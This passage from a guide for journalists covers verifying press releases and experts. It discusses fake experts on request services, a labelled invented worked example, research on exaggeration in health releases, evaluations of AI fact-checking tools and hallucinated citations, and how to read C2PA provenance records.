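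People can also lie about who they are on the phone. In June 2025 the *Telegraph* withdrew an interview with a man presented as a rich banker struggling with school fees, after it turned out that he had lied to the journalist about his identity. A financial services PR had set up the interview. Software can imitate a face or a voice during a call. The best protection is for the reporter to ring the employer's switchboard and ask for the expert by name. This confirms that the person on the phone is the expert on record, and it catches an impostor using a real doctor's name.

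Calls take time, so a newsroom may ring only the experts who look suspicious. Suppose it is about to quote 100 experts it knows only from email, and ten of them don't exist, which is roughly the rate in the tabloid sample. Suppose too that eight of the ten fake experts and 18 of the 90 real ones have thin online profiles. Calling only those 26 would miss two of the fake experts.

Calling only the 26 experts with thin profiles, at ten minutes each, takes four hours and 20 minutes. Only eight of the 26 are fakes, so a thin profile on its own proves little. If seven of the fakes and two of the 18 real experts avoid the call, the newsroom drops all nine. It will still quote three invented experts, one because somebody answered the phone and two because their profiles looked good enough to avoid a call.

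Ringing all 100 would take nearly 17 hours. It would probably expose most of the remaining fakes, but the newsroom would also lose more real experts who are too busy to talk. A newsroom could reasonably ring everyone who gives advice on health or money, and only the suspicious ones on lower-risk subjects such as cushions.

### Three investigations and what they established

CBS News, the *New York Post*, *Business Insider* and others quoted James Allen of Billpin as a finance expert dozens of times. Qwoted flagged his account because it kept submitting AI-generated text and failed the service's checks. America's Financial Educators Council separately questioned his claimed qualifications. When Waugh made enquiries, Allen did not respond to several requests for proof that he exists. His LinkedIn profile disappeared and Billpin's website is now blank. A real person of that name may still have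 let somebody else run the account, as Bridges described.

**Dr Eleni Nicolaou** was supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus and the resident expert of Davincified, which sells paint-by-numbers kits. She appeared in the media more than 30 times in a few months, according to *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026). *Forbes* ran her tips on home offices, *Tom's Guide* quoted her on sunlight and *Vice* quoted her on which wall colour calms an anxious dog. Waugh found no trace of a practice, every online profile led back to Davincified, and nobody answered requests to verify her identity. Software also flagged the portrait and much of the writing as AI-generated. Qwoted removed her profile after her details proved false.

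The headline describes the therapist as AI-generated, but the article says only that Press Gazette could not verify that she exists. The lack of a traceable practice is better evidence than the portrait that she isn't real, because many real people use AI headshots, but a therapist who wants patients has to be findable.

The finance writers Nikolai Kuznetsov, Reuben Jackson, Luis Aureliano and Joe Liebkind got further into newsrooms because they had their own bylines. Waugh (2026), in *Prolific finance journalists facing questions over identities*, investigated them after a tip. Together they had written more than 1,000 articles, many promoting cryptocurrencies, for over 30 outlets, including *Forbes*. Their LinkedIn profiles were sparse and their pictures doubtful. None of the four answered, and none of the publications could vouch for them. One editor had regularly exchanged emails with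 Jackson but never got him onto a video call.

Waugh found that the four often praised coins whose issuers were clients of the Israeli PR firm Market Across. The address on Kuznetsov's old website matched that of InBound Junction, a company with the same founders, and Benzinga had tagged Jackson's articles with Market Across's name. These links don't show who wrote the articles. Market Across's managing partner, Itai Elizur, said its employees did not run the profiles, and mentioned that two former employees were in litigation with the company, in case they were the source. Investopedia and Tech.eu removed Liebkind's articles anyway. In September Waugh reported on four more similar writers, including Williamson, and Hacker Noon and *Information Age* took down their work.

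AI played a smaller part in this than the coverage suggests. Liebkind's last listed article was about six years old and Aureliano's about four. Both had stopped before ChatGPT existed, so a person presumably wrote their articles. Software for detecting AI-generated images was of limited help. It judged Aureliano's photo to be entirely natural, but the face closely resembles that of a chef in Tel Aviv. A reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online, is better for catching a stolen photo.

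Editors who pay contributors can also check the name on the invoice. The *Mississippi Free Press* published a column in April 2026 by an author who seemed ordinary until an invoice arrived in a different name, according to Tobitt. The editor then tried the social media links in the author's emails and found them all dead. Experts who give quotes for free don't send invoices, but trying to hire them is a quick way to check whether they exist. Nicolaou had no practice to book, and the four finance writers advertised no way to commission them, although most freelances badly want work.

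Failing to find an expert is weak grounds for a public accusation. Waugh and Ponsford first listed a relationships expert from the dating site Illicit Encounters as questionable, partly because a porn actress had used the same photo. The company replied that it had not supplied the photo and that the expert had worked in the business for 14 years, and Press Gazette took her off the list. An editor who can't confirm an expert before the deadline can leave out the quote without having to prove that the expert is fake.

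### What the request services can see

A reporter sees one plausible answer about cleaning cars, while a journalist request service may receive answers from the same person about gym clothes, dishwashers and human resources in the same week. Dan Brown of Handy Cleaners had commented on all of these topics. Qwoted's software flags accounts that pitch unusually often, and a human team vets them. Qwoted has banned hundreds of PR agencies, executives and supposed experts. It also disabled Santini's account soon after it opened, because the company couldn't confirm her credentials and had doubts about where she was logging in from.

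ResponseSource told Waugh that it checks whether the organisations that join are legitimate. That check covers the client, and both Cremers and Santini reached reporters through the service. Pressflow, a smaller British service, had 37 people sign up within a couple of hours in October 2025, after a colleague of its co-founder shared a link on X. It rejected 25 of them, including a nutritionist whose portrait showed her behind what looked like a three-foot banana. The co-founder still saw a flurry of AI text from the new accounts within minutes, so some fakes probably got in.

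Since August 2025 Qwoted has also used Pangram's detector. Users can check each pitch once before sending it, according to Qwoted's *Can I use AI to craft my pitch*, though they can run the same text through a detector elsewhere. The detector is more useful for spotting an account that sends AI text every day than for judging a single answer.

None of these services has published the share of fakes it misses, so their ban totals are better evidence of effort than of accuracy. Fakes also reach journalists by other routes. The identical comments Taylor received seem to have arrived outside the service where she had posted her request. Sourcee, another service, planned to make experts record every answer live on a webcam, which would stop mass-produced text but also put off real experts who are short of time. Even Qwoted advises journalists to keep their own system for checking sources.

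Publishers mostly discover that an expert is fake after running the story. Waugh (2025) reports in *Publishers delete and amend stories based on dubious experts* that News UK, Reach and Yahoo had removed or amended dozens of stories within days of the Santini investigation. Press Gazette now keeps a public list of more than 50 apparently invented experts, who together account for over 1,000 stories, and an editor can search an archive for those names in an afternoon. The list is less useful for checking new pitches, because a company can rename its expert in seconds.

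## Checking the claims in a release

A real company with a real chief executive can still issue a false claim. Once a reporter has confirmed the sender, there are six steps to checking what the release contains:

1. List the claims that somebody could check.
2. Rank them by the harm they would do if they were wrong.
3. Starting at the top, trace each claim to a primary record, such as a company filing, a dataset, a trial registry or a court document.
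4. Ask somebody with an opposing interest what is wrong or missing.
5. Attribute unconfirmed claims to the sender if they could do little harm.
6. Drop any claim that matters and that nobody can confirm before the deadline.

### Listing the claims and finding the records

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about politics, sets four conditions for a checkable claim that also work for press releases. A claim has to make sense on its own, be specific enough to verify, contain a single assertion and keep the meaning of the original. "Thousands of patients trust our safe new inhaler" therefore has to be split into at least two claims, one about how many patients trust the inhaler and one about whether it is safe.

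Writing down the list takes a few minutes and catches errors that a careful reader would miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts read AI answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, no more than three mentioned any one type of hallucination, and one caught a faulty citation only because it got the expert's own name wrong. They found many more errors when they went through a list of possible ones.

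Newsrooms decide which claims to check first by considering what people might do if they believed them. Readers might stop taking a medicine, sell shares or think badly of somebody the release accuses. A claim to be the market leader usually comes last.

A primary record is the document closest to the event, preferably one that the sender can't rewrite to fit the announcement. A news story that repeats the claim isn't a primary record. A company's filed accounts may show whether it could plausibly have as many customers as it claims. A trial registry lists the result that researchers planned to measure, so a reporter can see whether a drug company is now promoting a different one. The complaint in a lawsuit contains only one side's allegations, so a reporter needs the judgment for the court's findings.

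Sources with an opposing interest, such as a union or a competitor, often know where a release is weak, though their claims need checking too. Finding these sources is still largely the reporter's job, because the models that Spangher and colleagues tested were much better at suggesting angles than sources.

Attributing a claim shows readers where it came from, but not whether it is true. A subeditor usually writes the headline and may leave the attribution out, so the reporter should tell the subeditor which claims rest on the sender's word alone.

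### A worked example

The release below is invented, as are the company, the people and everything the reporter finds out.

> **Tarnfold launches damp sensor for rented homes**
>
> LEEDS – Tarnfold today launched Tarnfold Alert, the first damp sensor of its kind for rented homes. New research shows that 68% of UK tenants have lived with mould that their landlord refused to treat. More than 40,000 households already rely on Tarnfold to protect their health. "Every family deserves a safe and healthy home, and we are proud to be leading the way," said Helen Marsh, chief executive of Tarnfold. "Our innovative technology cuts landlords' repair bills by up to half." Tarnfold Alert costs £49 and is available now from the company's website.

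The survey figure comes first in the checks because it amounts to an accusation that landlords are neglectful. The customer number and the saving on repairs could persuade people to buy the sensor, while the "first of its kind" claim mostly makes the company look good. The times are estimates based on people answering the phone.

| Claim | Check | Time | What the reporter finds | Resulting sentence |
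|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% of tenants | Ask Tarnfold for the questions, the sample and the full results. Ring a landlords' association. | 25 min | 412 people answered a pop-up survey on Tarnfold's own website. | None. The claim goes. |
| 40,000 households | Ask what counts as a household. Look up the accounts. Ring a customer. | 20 min | The number counts app downloads. A housing association confirms that it uses the company's older sensors. | "One housing association has fitted Tarnfold's earlier sensors in 3,100 homes." |
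| Marsh's quote and the repair bills | Ring the switchboard and ask for Marsh. | 15 min | Marsh approved the words, but the saving comes from one landlord with 60 flats. | "Marsh said one landlord had halved its repair bill, but Tarnfold has not run a trial." |
| First of its kind | Search for similar products. Ask a competitor. | 10 min | A competitor has sold one since 2023. | "Tarnfold has launched a £49 damp sensor for rented homes." |

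Including five minutes to list and rank the claims, the whole job takes 75 minutes, 15 minutes more than each story gets in the time budget for a small newsroom.

The survey's sample is biased because it came from visitors to a damp company's website, who are likely to have damp. A larger sample of them would be no better. If Tarnfold had picked 412 tenants at random, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points either way, which is good enough for a news story.

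The accounts can't prove the customer number, but they can make it look doubtful. If 40,000 households had each paid £49, Tarnfold would have taken nearly £2 million. If the accounts showed two employees and £60,000 in the bank, a reporter would have reason to ask the company to explain the difference.

A reporter can disprove a "first of its kind" claim by finding one competing product but can hardly ever confirm it, because the company decides what counts as the same kind. Cutting the phrase without checking it saves ten minutes, and readers lose no useful information.

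Marsh's first remark contains no claim to check, but the phone call was still worth making. It confirmed that she had approved the quote, and a question about the repair bills led to a more useful quote.

A reporter with only 15 minutes could confirm the price on Tarnfold's website, ring the switchboard to make sure the launch is real, and publish the last sentence in the table as a short notice.

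### What AI drafting adds

An LLM working from a few lines of notes could have produced every fault in the Tarnfold release, and so could a person in a hurry. But some of the faults are more likely with an LLM, and those need particular checks.

A release written with AI may contain invented statistics and citations. "New research shows" is a warning sign when no researcher, date or title follows, but a full reference isn't proof either. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), 35.3% of the references from five models first released that year were fabricated, and only 31.8% were correct in every detail. The tests included small models as well as flagships, so the rates don't describe the best systems. They also measured only whether the reference was accurate, not whether the paper supported the claim next to it, so a reporter has to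 open the paper and find the number.

**Invented quotes.** An LLM drafting a release or pitch may invent a quote, and the draft may go out without anyone showing the quote to the person named. Reporters' own tools can invent quotes too. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* (2026) describes a journalism conference where speakers mentioned newsroom tools that had invented quotes in summaries. Their remedies included calling the source back and checking each quote against the original document.

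**Opinions presented as fact.** Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the American legal fight over TikTok and asked questions a reporter might ask. Twelve of the 40 answers contained a hallucination. Most of these were baseless descriptions of a document's purpose or audience, or opinions presented as fact, such as a senator's, rather than made-up names or numbers. In a company release, the same kind of error could turn an analyst's guess that a market might double into a statement that it will. Reporters should ask who is the source of each claim stated as fact.

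A smoothly worded release can contain little information. The W. P. Carey release was full of details that fitted only one deal, but Marsh's line about a safe and healthy home would suit any company that sells paint, boilers or burglar alarms. Reporters can check how much a release contains by deleting every sentence that a competitor could use unchanged. In the Tarnfold release, that removes most of the quote and leaves the price, the number of customers and the survey. Even a release that looks complete can leave out who ran the survey or what the sensor measures.

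Nobody appears to have published an error rate for corporate releases drafted with AI. The nearest figure comes from *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), which reports signs of factual hallucination in about 3% of the 983 AI-generated news articles that researchers read. About seven articles contradicted known facts, and about 22 contained details that nobody could corroborate. The 30% in the TikTok study is higher partly because Hagar and colleagues also counted unsupported interpretation. Neither figure can be assumed to apply to releases that a press officer has edited and a client has approved. Showing whether AI has made releases less accurate would also require an error count for human-written ones.

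### How exaggeration passes from releases into news

The best evidence on misleading claims in releases predates LLMs and comes from universities. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues at Cardiff University, 2014) compared 462 health-related releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 resulting news stories.

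The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration in releases: advice more direct than the paper's, a correlation presented as a cause, and a finding from animals or cells applied to people. In the second kind, a paper might report that people under stress drink more wine, and the release might say that stress makes people drink more wine. Coding one paper with its release and news stories took three to four hours.

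In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives percentages from both studies.

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases containing it | News containing it when the release did | News containing it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, 2011 | 40 | 58 | 17 |
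| Advice, 2014–15 | 51 | 49 | 60 |
| Correlation as cause, 2011 | 33 | 81 | 18 |
| Correlation as cause, 2014–15 | 27 | 82 | 16 |
| Animals or cells to people, 2011 | 36 | 86 | 10 |
| Animals or cells to people, 2014–15 | 21 | 72 | 9 |

The results for causal claims and animal studies held up well, but the link for advice disappeared. Bratton and colleagues suspect this is because of how exaggerated advice was defined. A press officer who reports a benefit of chocolate and adds that people shouldn't eat too much of it has technically given new advice, but hasn't exaggerated anything.

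Sumner and colleagues also give the link for causal claims as an odds ratio of 20, which is easy to misreport as "20 times more likely." About 81% of stories exaggerated when the release did, and 18% when it didn't. The odds were therefore about 81 to 19 and 18 to 82, and dividing the first by the second gives roughly 20. But exaggeration was about four and a half times as common after an exaggerated release. A reporter who sees "20 times more likely" in a release should ask for the two percentages.

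It's unclear whether exaggerated releases get more coverage. In 2011, 57% of releases with inflated causal claims made the news, against 50% of the others, a gap that chance could explain. But a Dutch study of 129 university releases found that exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to be covered.

Both Cardiff studies are observational. Some findings are easy to misread, and a journalist working only from the paper could have made the same mistake, so the studies can't show whether the release was responsible. To test this, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices and 312 releases, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. For randomly chosen releases, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, or a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices could refuse these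 suggestions.

The randomised comparison found little difference. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when the team had set out to correct the claims in the release and in 52% when it hadn't, and the difference for the main claims in the text was too small to be significant. Press offices had already become more cautious on their own, so the releases in each group were very similar. When Adams and colleagues grouped the releases by their final content instead of by random assignment, 60% of headlines matched the evidence if the release did, compared with 32% if it didn't, but this is again only a correlation.

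Explicit caveats appeared in 20% of the news stories when the release had one and in under 1% when it didn't. Reporters usually dropped the release's caveat and almost never added their own. Including a caveat didn't reduce coverage.

Better releases would therefore help, but only modestly. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020), the share of releases with overstated causal claims fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% a year later, after the first study had attracted wide attention. The fall may have been partly chance, since the share in 2011 was 19%. Bratton and colleagues estimate that about 70% of stories overstate causation when the release does and 15% when it doesn't. At those rates, the improvement in releases would reduce the share of overstated stories from about 30% to 22%. The observed share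 fell from 30% to 20%, a drop too small to confirm with a sample of that size.

A reporter can catch most of these problems in a few minutes by checking a science release against its paper. The abstract usually shows whether the study involved people and whether it was an experiment. But a release can match its paper and still overstate the findings, because an estimated 40% of the papers on correlational research in the 2020 study already made causal claims.

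None of this research measures how often companies exaggerate. A university release is usually based on a public, peer-reviewed paper and approved by a scientist. Most company releases have neither, so researchers lack an obvious baseline for judging exaggeration, and sales departments have different reasons to overstate than laboratories do. The finding that reporters tend to keep the strength of a release's wording probably does apply to companies, since reporters have little time to test the claims in either kind of release.

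### What AI fact-checking tools can do

AI tools are useful for the first two steps, listing and ranking. *Der Spiegel* has built a prototype that extracts names, dates and other factual statements from an article, searches the web for evidence and gives each statement a confidence score, according to the Online News Association's *Case Study*. Fact-checkers then look into the low-scoring statements. The association describes the expected savings but gives no measurements. The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) reports that the fact-checking organisations Full Fact and Maldita use LLMs to pick out claims from millions of sentences, and that a newer version ranks the claims by potential harm.

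Judging whether a claim is true is harder, particularly when the claim is new. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already checked. Web search helped only moderately, even though the answers were online. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the models' average score more than tripled. A newsroom can't use that method on a new release, because nobody has written the fact-check yet.

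AI models can also mistake genuine news about new events for fabrication. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), four models that couldn't look anything up flagged at least 92% of fabricated news articles, but also between 20% and 68% of genuine ones. A tool that behaves like this would lead reporters to investigate many honest announcements.

The claims that matter most may also be the hardest for a model to check. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six LLMs on 1,913 Japanese claims, and all six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details. An overall accuracy score doesn't show this difference. A tool could confirm Tarnfold's address, its price and Marsh's job title but misjudge the survey claim.

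AI tools give mixed results for gathering background. In CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), Hilke Schellmann and colleagues found that three of four chatbots wrote better 200-word summaries of council meetings than people did. The chatbots' 500-word summaries left out about half the facts in the human versions. Schellmann also tried five research tools that might help a reporter judge a pitch about a "groundbreaking" study. Most found less than 6% of the papers that human experts had cited on the same subject. Newer models have replaced all four chatbots, so the scores are out of date, but a newsroom can easily repeat the test with the tools it uses now.

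The *New York Times* built a tool to search the documents about Jeffrey Epstein that became public in early 2026. More than 100 journalists asked it 4,500 questions in about four months, and at least 20 of its reports contributed to published articles, according to *Epstein Files Engine* (2026). The newsroom told reporters not to trust the tool's statistics and to check every finding against the cited document. The tool helps reporters find a relevant page among thousands, which they need to do less often with a one-page press release.

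In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people recruited online to rate the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from an AI model. The raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a fact-checking AI with web search was right 87.7% of the time. The AI did worse than people only on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, scoring 60.5% against 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Leaving only those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the AI's search results as well raised it to 91.3%.

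Showing raters the AI's verdict made them rely on it too much. Search results and quoted evidence worked better, although even these stopped helping once the raters had gained practice. The raters weren't journalists and the sentences they rated weren't from press releases, but an editor could reasonably ask a tool for links and passages rather than a verdict. Journalists seem to want this. The reporters whom Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila (2025) interviewed for *How can AI agents support journalists' work?* insisted on links to the original posts.

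Professional fact-checkers are cautious about AI too. In *Co-FactChecker* (2026), two fact-checkers and three researchers worked with an AI model on 14 claims and rated its practical usefulness at 3.3 out of 5. They complained that they had to correct the model's basic mistakes when they wanted to build on its analysis.

### Whether the tools add checking capacity

A tool adds verification capacity only if reviewing its output takes less time than doing the work by hand and the finished story has no more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) collects evidence on both speed and errors. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, GPT-5 made experts between 1.12 and 1.39 times as fast, including the time they spent reviewing its work and redoing what failed. At that rate, a newsroom with time for five one-hour checks a week could do between five and a half and seven. Newer models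 may do better, and GDPval doesn't test the checking of press releases.

Phone calls limit how much time a tool can save. In the Tarnfold example, suppose that 40 of the 75 minutes go to calls and 35 to reading and searching. If a tool did all the reading and searching instantly and the reporter needed ten minutes to review the results, the job would take 50 minutes. Even if the results needed no review, the calls would still take 40 minutes.

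Skipping checks to save time can let errors through. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs, each with nine figures from American company filings, that another AI had drafted. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Because the reviewer was software, the experiment gives only a hint about how reporters would behave, since they may be more careful or more tired.

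A newsroom can find out how far to trust a tool by checking all of its output for a while. As with an AI text detector, if 300 checks in a row find no errors, the tool's error rate is probably below 1%, but only for the kind of claim tested.

Lijo also suggests deciding whether a faster but less accurate tool is worth using by dividing the minutes saved per task by the increase in the error rate. If a tool saves 25 minutes on a release but lets through three extra errors in every 100, it saves time overall only if the average error takes less than 833 minutes, or about 14 hours, to correct. A wrong price for a damp sensor takes minutes to correct, but a false accusation against a landlord could occupy an editor and a lawyer for weeks, so a reporter should check that claim by hand.

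## Reading provenance records: C2PA and other marks

Some of the photographs and PDFs that companies attach to press releases contain a provenance record, which shows what tool made the file, how people changed it afterwards and sometimes who published it. The main standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony. The public label for the records is Content Credentials. A reporter can read one in a minute or two, but IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, warns that Content Credentials don't show whether the content is true.

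### How a camera makes a record

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, gives the example of somebody taking a picture with a camera that supports the standard. The camera works through these steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. They may include the camera's make, the location and a thumbnail, a small copy of the picture.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture and adds it as another assertion. A hash is a short code that a program works out from a file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different code.
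3. It lists the assertions in one document, called the claim, with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anybody can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate that identifies the signer.
5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the picture file.

The hash ties the manifest to one particular file. Without it, a forger could cut the manifest out of a genuine photograph and paste it into a fake.

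If the photographer then crops the picture in Photoshop, which also supports the standard, Photoshop can add a second manifest that lists the crop and refers back to the first. An edited photo can therefore still have a good record.

### What a validator reports

A validator, such as IPTC's Origin Verify website, is a program that reads the manifest. It calls a manifest well-formed if the contents follow the specification's rules. A well-formed manifest is also valid if nobody has changed it since the tool signed it and the signer's certificate was in date and not revoked. A valid manifest is also trusted if the certificate comes from an authority on a list that the validator accepts. Separately, the validator recalculates the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

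C2PA runs the main list of accepted authorities, and vets cameras and software before it lets them sign under that list. C2PA (2025) describes another list, for services that issue time stamps certifying when a tool signed a file. A manifest without a time stamp stops being valid when its certificate expires, so a genuine picture from a company's archive can fail validation because of its age.

### Who the signer is

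A valid C2PA signature usually identifies a product as the file's signer. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that since version 2.0 of the specification, released in January 2024, the main signature has identified the device or software that made or changed the file. A photo from a company's press office may therefore have a valid signature that identifies a Sony camera but not the company. To attach its name, the company has to add an identity assertion, a separate statement that it signs with its own certificate.

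The claim also separates the signing tool's own statements from those it only collected. A caption that a press officer types counts as collected, so the signer does not vouch for it. The signer doesn't vouch for location data in the ordinary part of the file either, unless the tool has also added it to the manifest as its own assertion.

IPTC runs a separate list for news publishers, the Verified News Publishers List. Its *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* names the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcaster WDR and the news agency AFP among those involved. IPTC confirms that an applicant publishes news but doesn't judge the quality or truth of that news. The list helps readers and other newsrooms recognise a publisher's files. It is of little use to an editor checking press releases, because the companies that send them aren't news publishers and can't join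 it.

A company can still buy a certificate in its own name. DigiCert (2026), which issues certificates, launched a service in April that lets organisations sign their media without building a signing system. A certificate is only as reliable as the issuer's checks on the applicant. The Vinci forger built an imitation website, but another forger could register a company with a similar name and apply for a real certificate.

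### One photograph in four states

Suppose Tarnfold, the fictional maker of damp sensors, had attached a photograph of a black, mouldy wall to its release, with the caption "A rented flat in Leeds, where the landlord refused to act." The table shows what a reporter can learn from the photograph's provenance record.

| Record | What the validator finds | What the reporter may conclude | What to do next |
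|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, from a known signer | The manifest is trusted and the hash matches | The named tool signed this picture, and nobody has changed it since | Check the caption with the tenant and the landlord |
| Valid, from an unknown signer | The manifest is valid but not trusted, and the hash matches | Somebody signed this picture, and nobody has changed it since | Treat the photo as unsigned, or confirm the certificate by phone |
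| Broken | The hash doesn't match, or somebody has altered the manifest | The picture or its record has changed, for reasons unknown | Ask for the original file |
| None | There is no manifest to read | Nothing | Ask for the original and search for other copies online |

**A valid record from a known signer** might show that a Sony camera took the picture on 3 March and that somebody cropped it in Photoshop. That is good evidence that no AI tool generated the file. It doesn't show that the wall in the picture is in a rented flat or that the landlord refused to do anything. The camera would also sign a photograph of a screen displaying an AI image, which the specification calls a "picture-of-picture attack".

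A valid record can also give a reporter reason to doubt a photo. In July 2026 C2PA published a guide to the field in which a tool declares whether a model generated the picture, AI enhanced it, a device captured it or a person edited it. If the record comes from an image generator and labels the mouldy wall as AI-generated, the reporter can rely on that label, because a forger has no reason to add it. The reporter can then ask Tarnfold why it captioned the image as a real flat.

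Even careful signers sign things that aren't true. CISO2CISO describes how the BBC checked a TikTok video of an attack, confirmed the location, and found that someone had added the sound of gunfire later. The BBC then signed the video to show that it had checked it. Anyone who saw the valid signature but didn't read the BBC's findings could think the gunfire was real. Similarly, a signature from the Thai police station that published the picture of officers in drag would have confirmed the source of a false picture.

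A trusted signer can also have a security flaw. According to Wikipedia's *Content Credentials*, a fault in Nikon's Z6 III camera in 2025 let people combine inauthentic images with real photographs and still get a valid signature. Nikon revoked the certificates, which stops new fakes, but real photos from the same cameras may have lost their valid status if they lacked a trusted time stamp.

**A valid record from an unknown signer** is weak evidence, because anyone can use free software to create a key, issue themselves a certificate and sign a fake. Genuine files can get this result too. According to IPTC, Leica and Nikon released cameras that use older versions of C2PA, and the rules about who can sign have since become stricter. The specification lets a validator keep a private "address book" of certificates its user trusts. If a council sends signed photos every week, an editor can ring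 its press office once, confirm the certificate and add it to the address book. The validator will then recognise the council's files, so the editor won't need to call about who sent each photo, but may still need to call about what it shows.

**A broken record** usually has an ordinary explanation, such as a press officer resizing the picture for email in a program that doesn't support C2PA. IPTC points out that software can't tell malicious changes from innocent ones. A reporter sometimes can, because the manifest may still contain a thumbnail made at signing. If the thumbnail shows the same wall with more of the room around it, someone cropped the picture. If it shows a clean wall, Tarnfold needs to explain the difference.

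Reporters will find no provenance record in most files. The photographer may have used an older camera, or the company's website may have removed the record.

### Recovering a record that somebody has removed

IPTC says C2PA metadata is removable by design, because many programs strip metadata for legitimate reasons and could break if they were forced to keep it. The C2PA specification therefore offers a second way to link a picture to its manifest. A copy of the manifest is stored in an online database, and a validator can use one of two methods to find it from the picture itself.

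A fingerprint is a code that software calculates from how a picture looks, so a smaller or slightly altered copy still produces a similar code. An invisible watermark is an identifier hidden in the pixels. Both can survive cropping, rotation and screenshots, any of which would change an ordinary hash.

Watermarks and fingerprints both rely on statistical matching, so they sometimes miss a match or find a false one. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail in the database so that somebody can confirm that the two pictures are the same. Because the match is approximate, a recovered record shows where the picture probably came from but can't show that the copy in the reporter's inbox is unchanged.

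There is also no single watermark to look for. Most watermarking systems are proprietary, because a watermark is easier to remove if people know how it works. Adobe published the details of its TrustMark system, so TrustMark protects only against accidental removal. Google's Gemini adds a C2PA record and Google's watermark, SynthID, to the images it generates, and OpenAI has announced it will use SynthID too. If a lookup finds nothing, probably nobody marked the picture or stored its manifest.

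### PDFs, emails and newswires

A journalist usually receives a press release as a PDF, a Word document or the text of an email. C2PA supports all three, but its support for plain text is new and awkward.

The 2025 edition of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification describes how to embed a manifest in a PDF. The manifest can cover the whole document or a single image inside it, so an unsigned release may contain a signed photo. The PDF can also have an ordinary PDF signature, which covers the entire document, including the manifest.

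Plain text has nowhere to put a manifest, so C2PA writes it in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character on a computer, has 256 "variation selectors", which normally tell a program which version of a symbol to show. There is one for each possible value of a byte, so software can encode any manifest in them. According to *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of a program that does this, the hidden record survives copying and pasting, but the specification recommends the method only where nothing else is feasible. Version 2.4 of the specification also defines methods for web pages and for structured text such as source code, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

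A manifest of 10,000 bytes would add 10,000 invisible characters to a 560-word release with about 3,500 visible ones. Constable and Hadley (2026) told the committee that maintains Unicode about the scheme in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*. Newsroom software may well delete characters it doesn't expect, and the hash no longer matches once a reporter changes a comma, so the record is useful only for checking the text as it arrived. C2PA's implementation guidance also describes keeping a text file's manifest in an online repository instead.

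No press release newswire appears on IPTC's July 2026 list of organisations that publicly use C2PA, and none seems to have announced that it signs the releases it distributes. It is unclear how much a newswire's signature would help. It would show that nobody had altered the release after the newswire sent it, but not that the release was genuine, since GlobeNewswire would have signed the forged Walmart release like any other.

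Walmart's own signature would be more useful, if Walmart signed every release and journalists knew it did. An unsigned announcement about Litecoin would then have immediately looked suspicious. Tauth Labs, which issues such credentials, promotes signing for this purpose and uses the term "shadow content" for fakes that circulate around earnings reports and mergers. Until companies routinely sign their releases, reporters will learn more, and sooner, by calling the press office.

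### How widely people use the records

In February 2026, C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of Content Credentials. IPTC, which also promotes the standard, writes that many organisations are still working on support and that not all have launched. IPTC's list of public implementations names 15 organisations, including IPTC itself, so many of the 6,000 may be supporters who don't yet sign anything.

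Provenance records are most common on AI images. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all embed them in what their tools generate. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony make cameras that can sign pictures, mostly expensive models for professionals, and Google has added support to its Pixel phones. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds records to pictures edited with AI on the phone. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts, and the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada have started to sign some of their material.

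Records are harder to check once a file reaches a website. TikTok reads the record when a video is uploaded and automatically labels AI content. LinkedIn shows a "cr" symbol on signed pictures, and clicking it brings up the signer's name. But LinkedIn removes the record from the copy it displays, so a reporter who downloads that copy can't check the record. Most browsers don't show records unless the reader installs an extension. IPTC doesn't report how often files keep their records after an upload.

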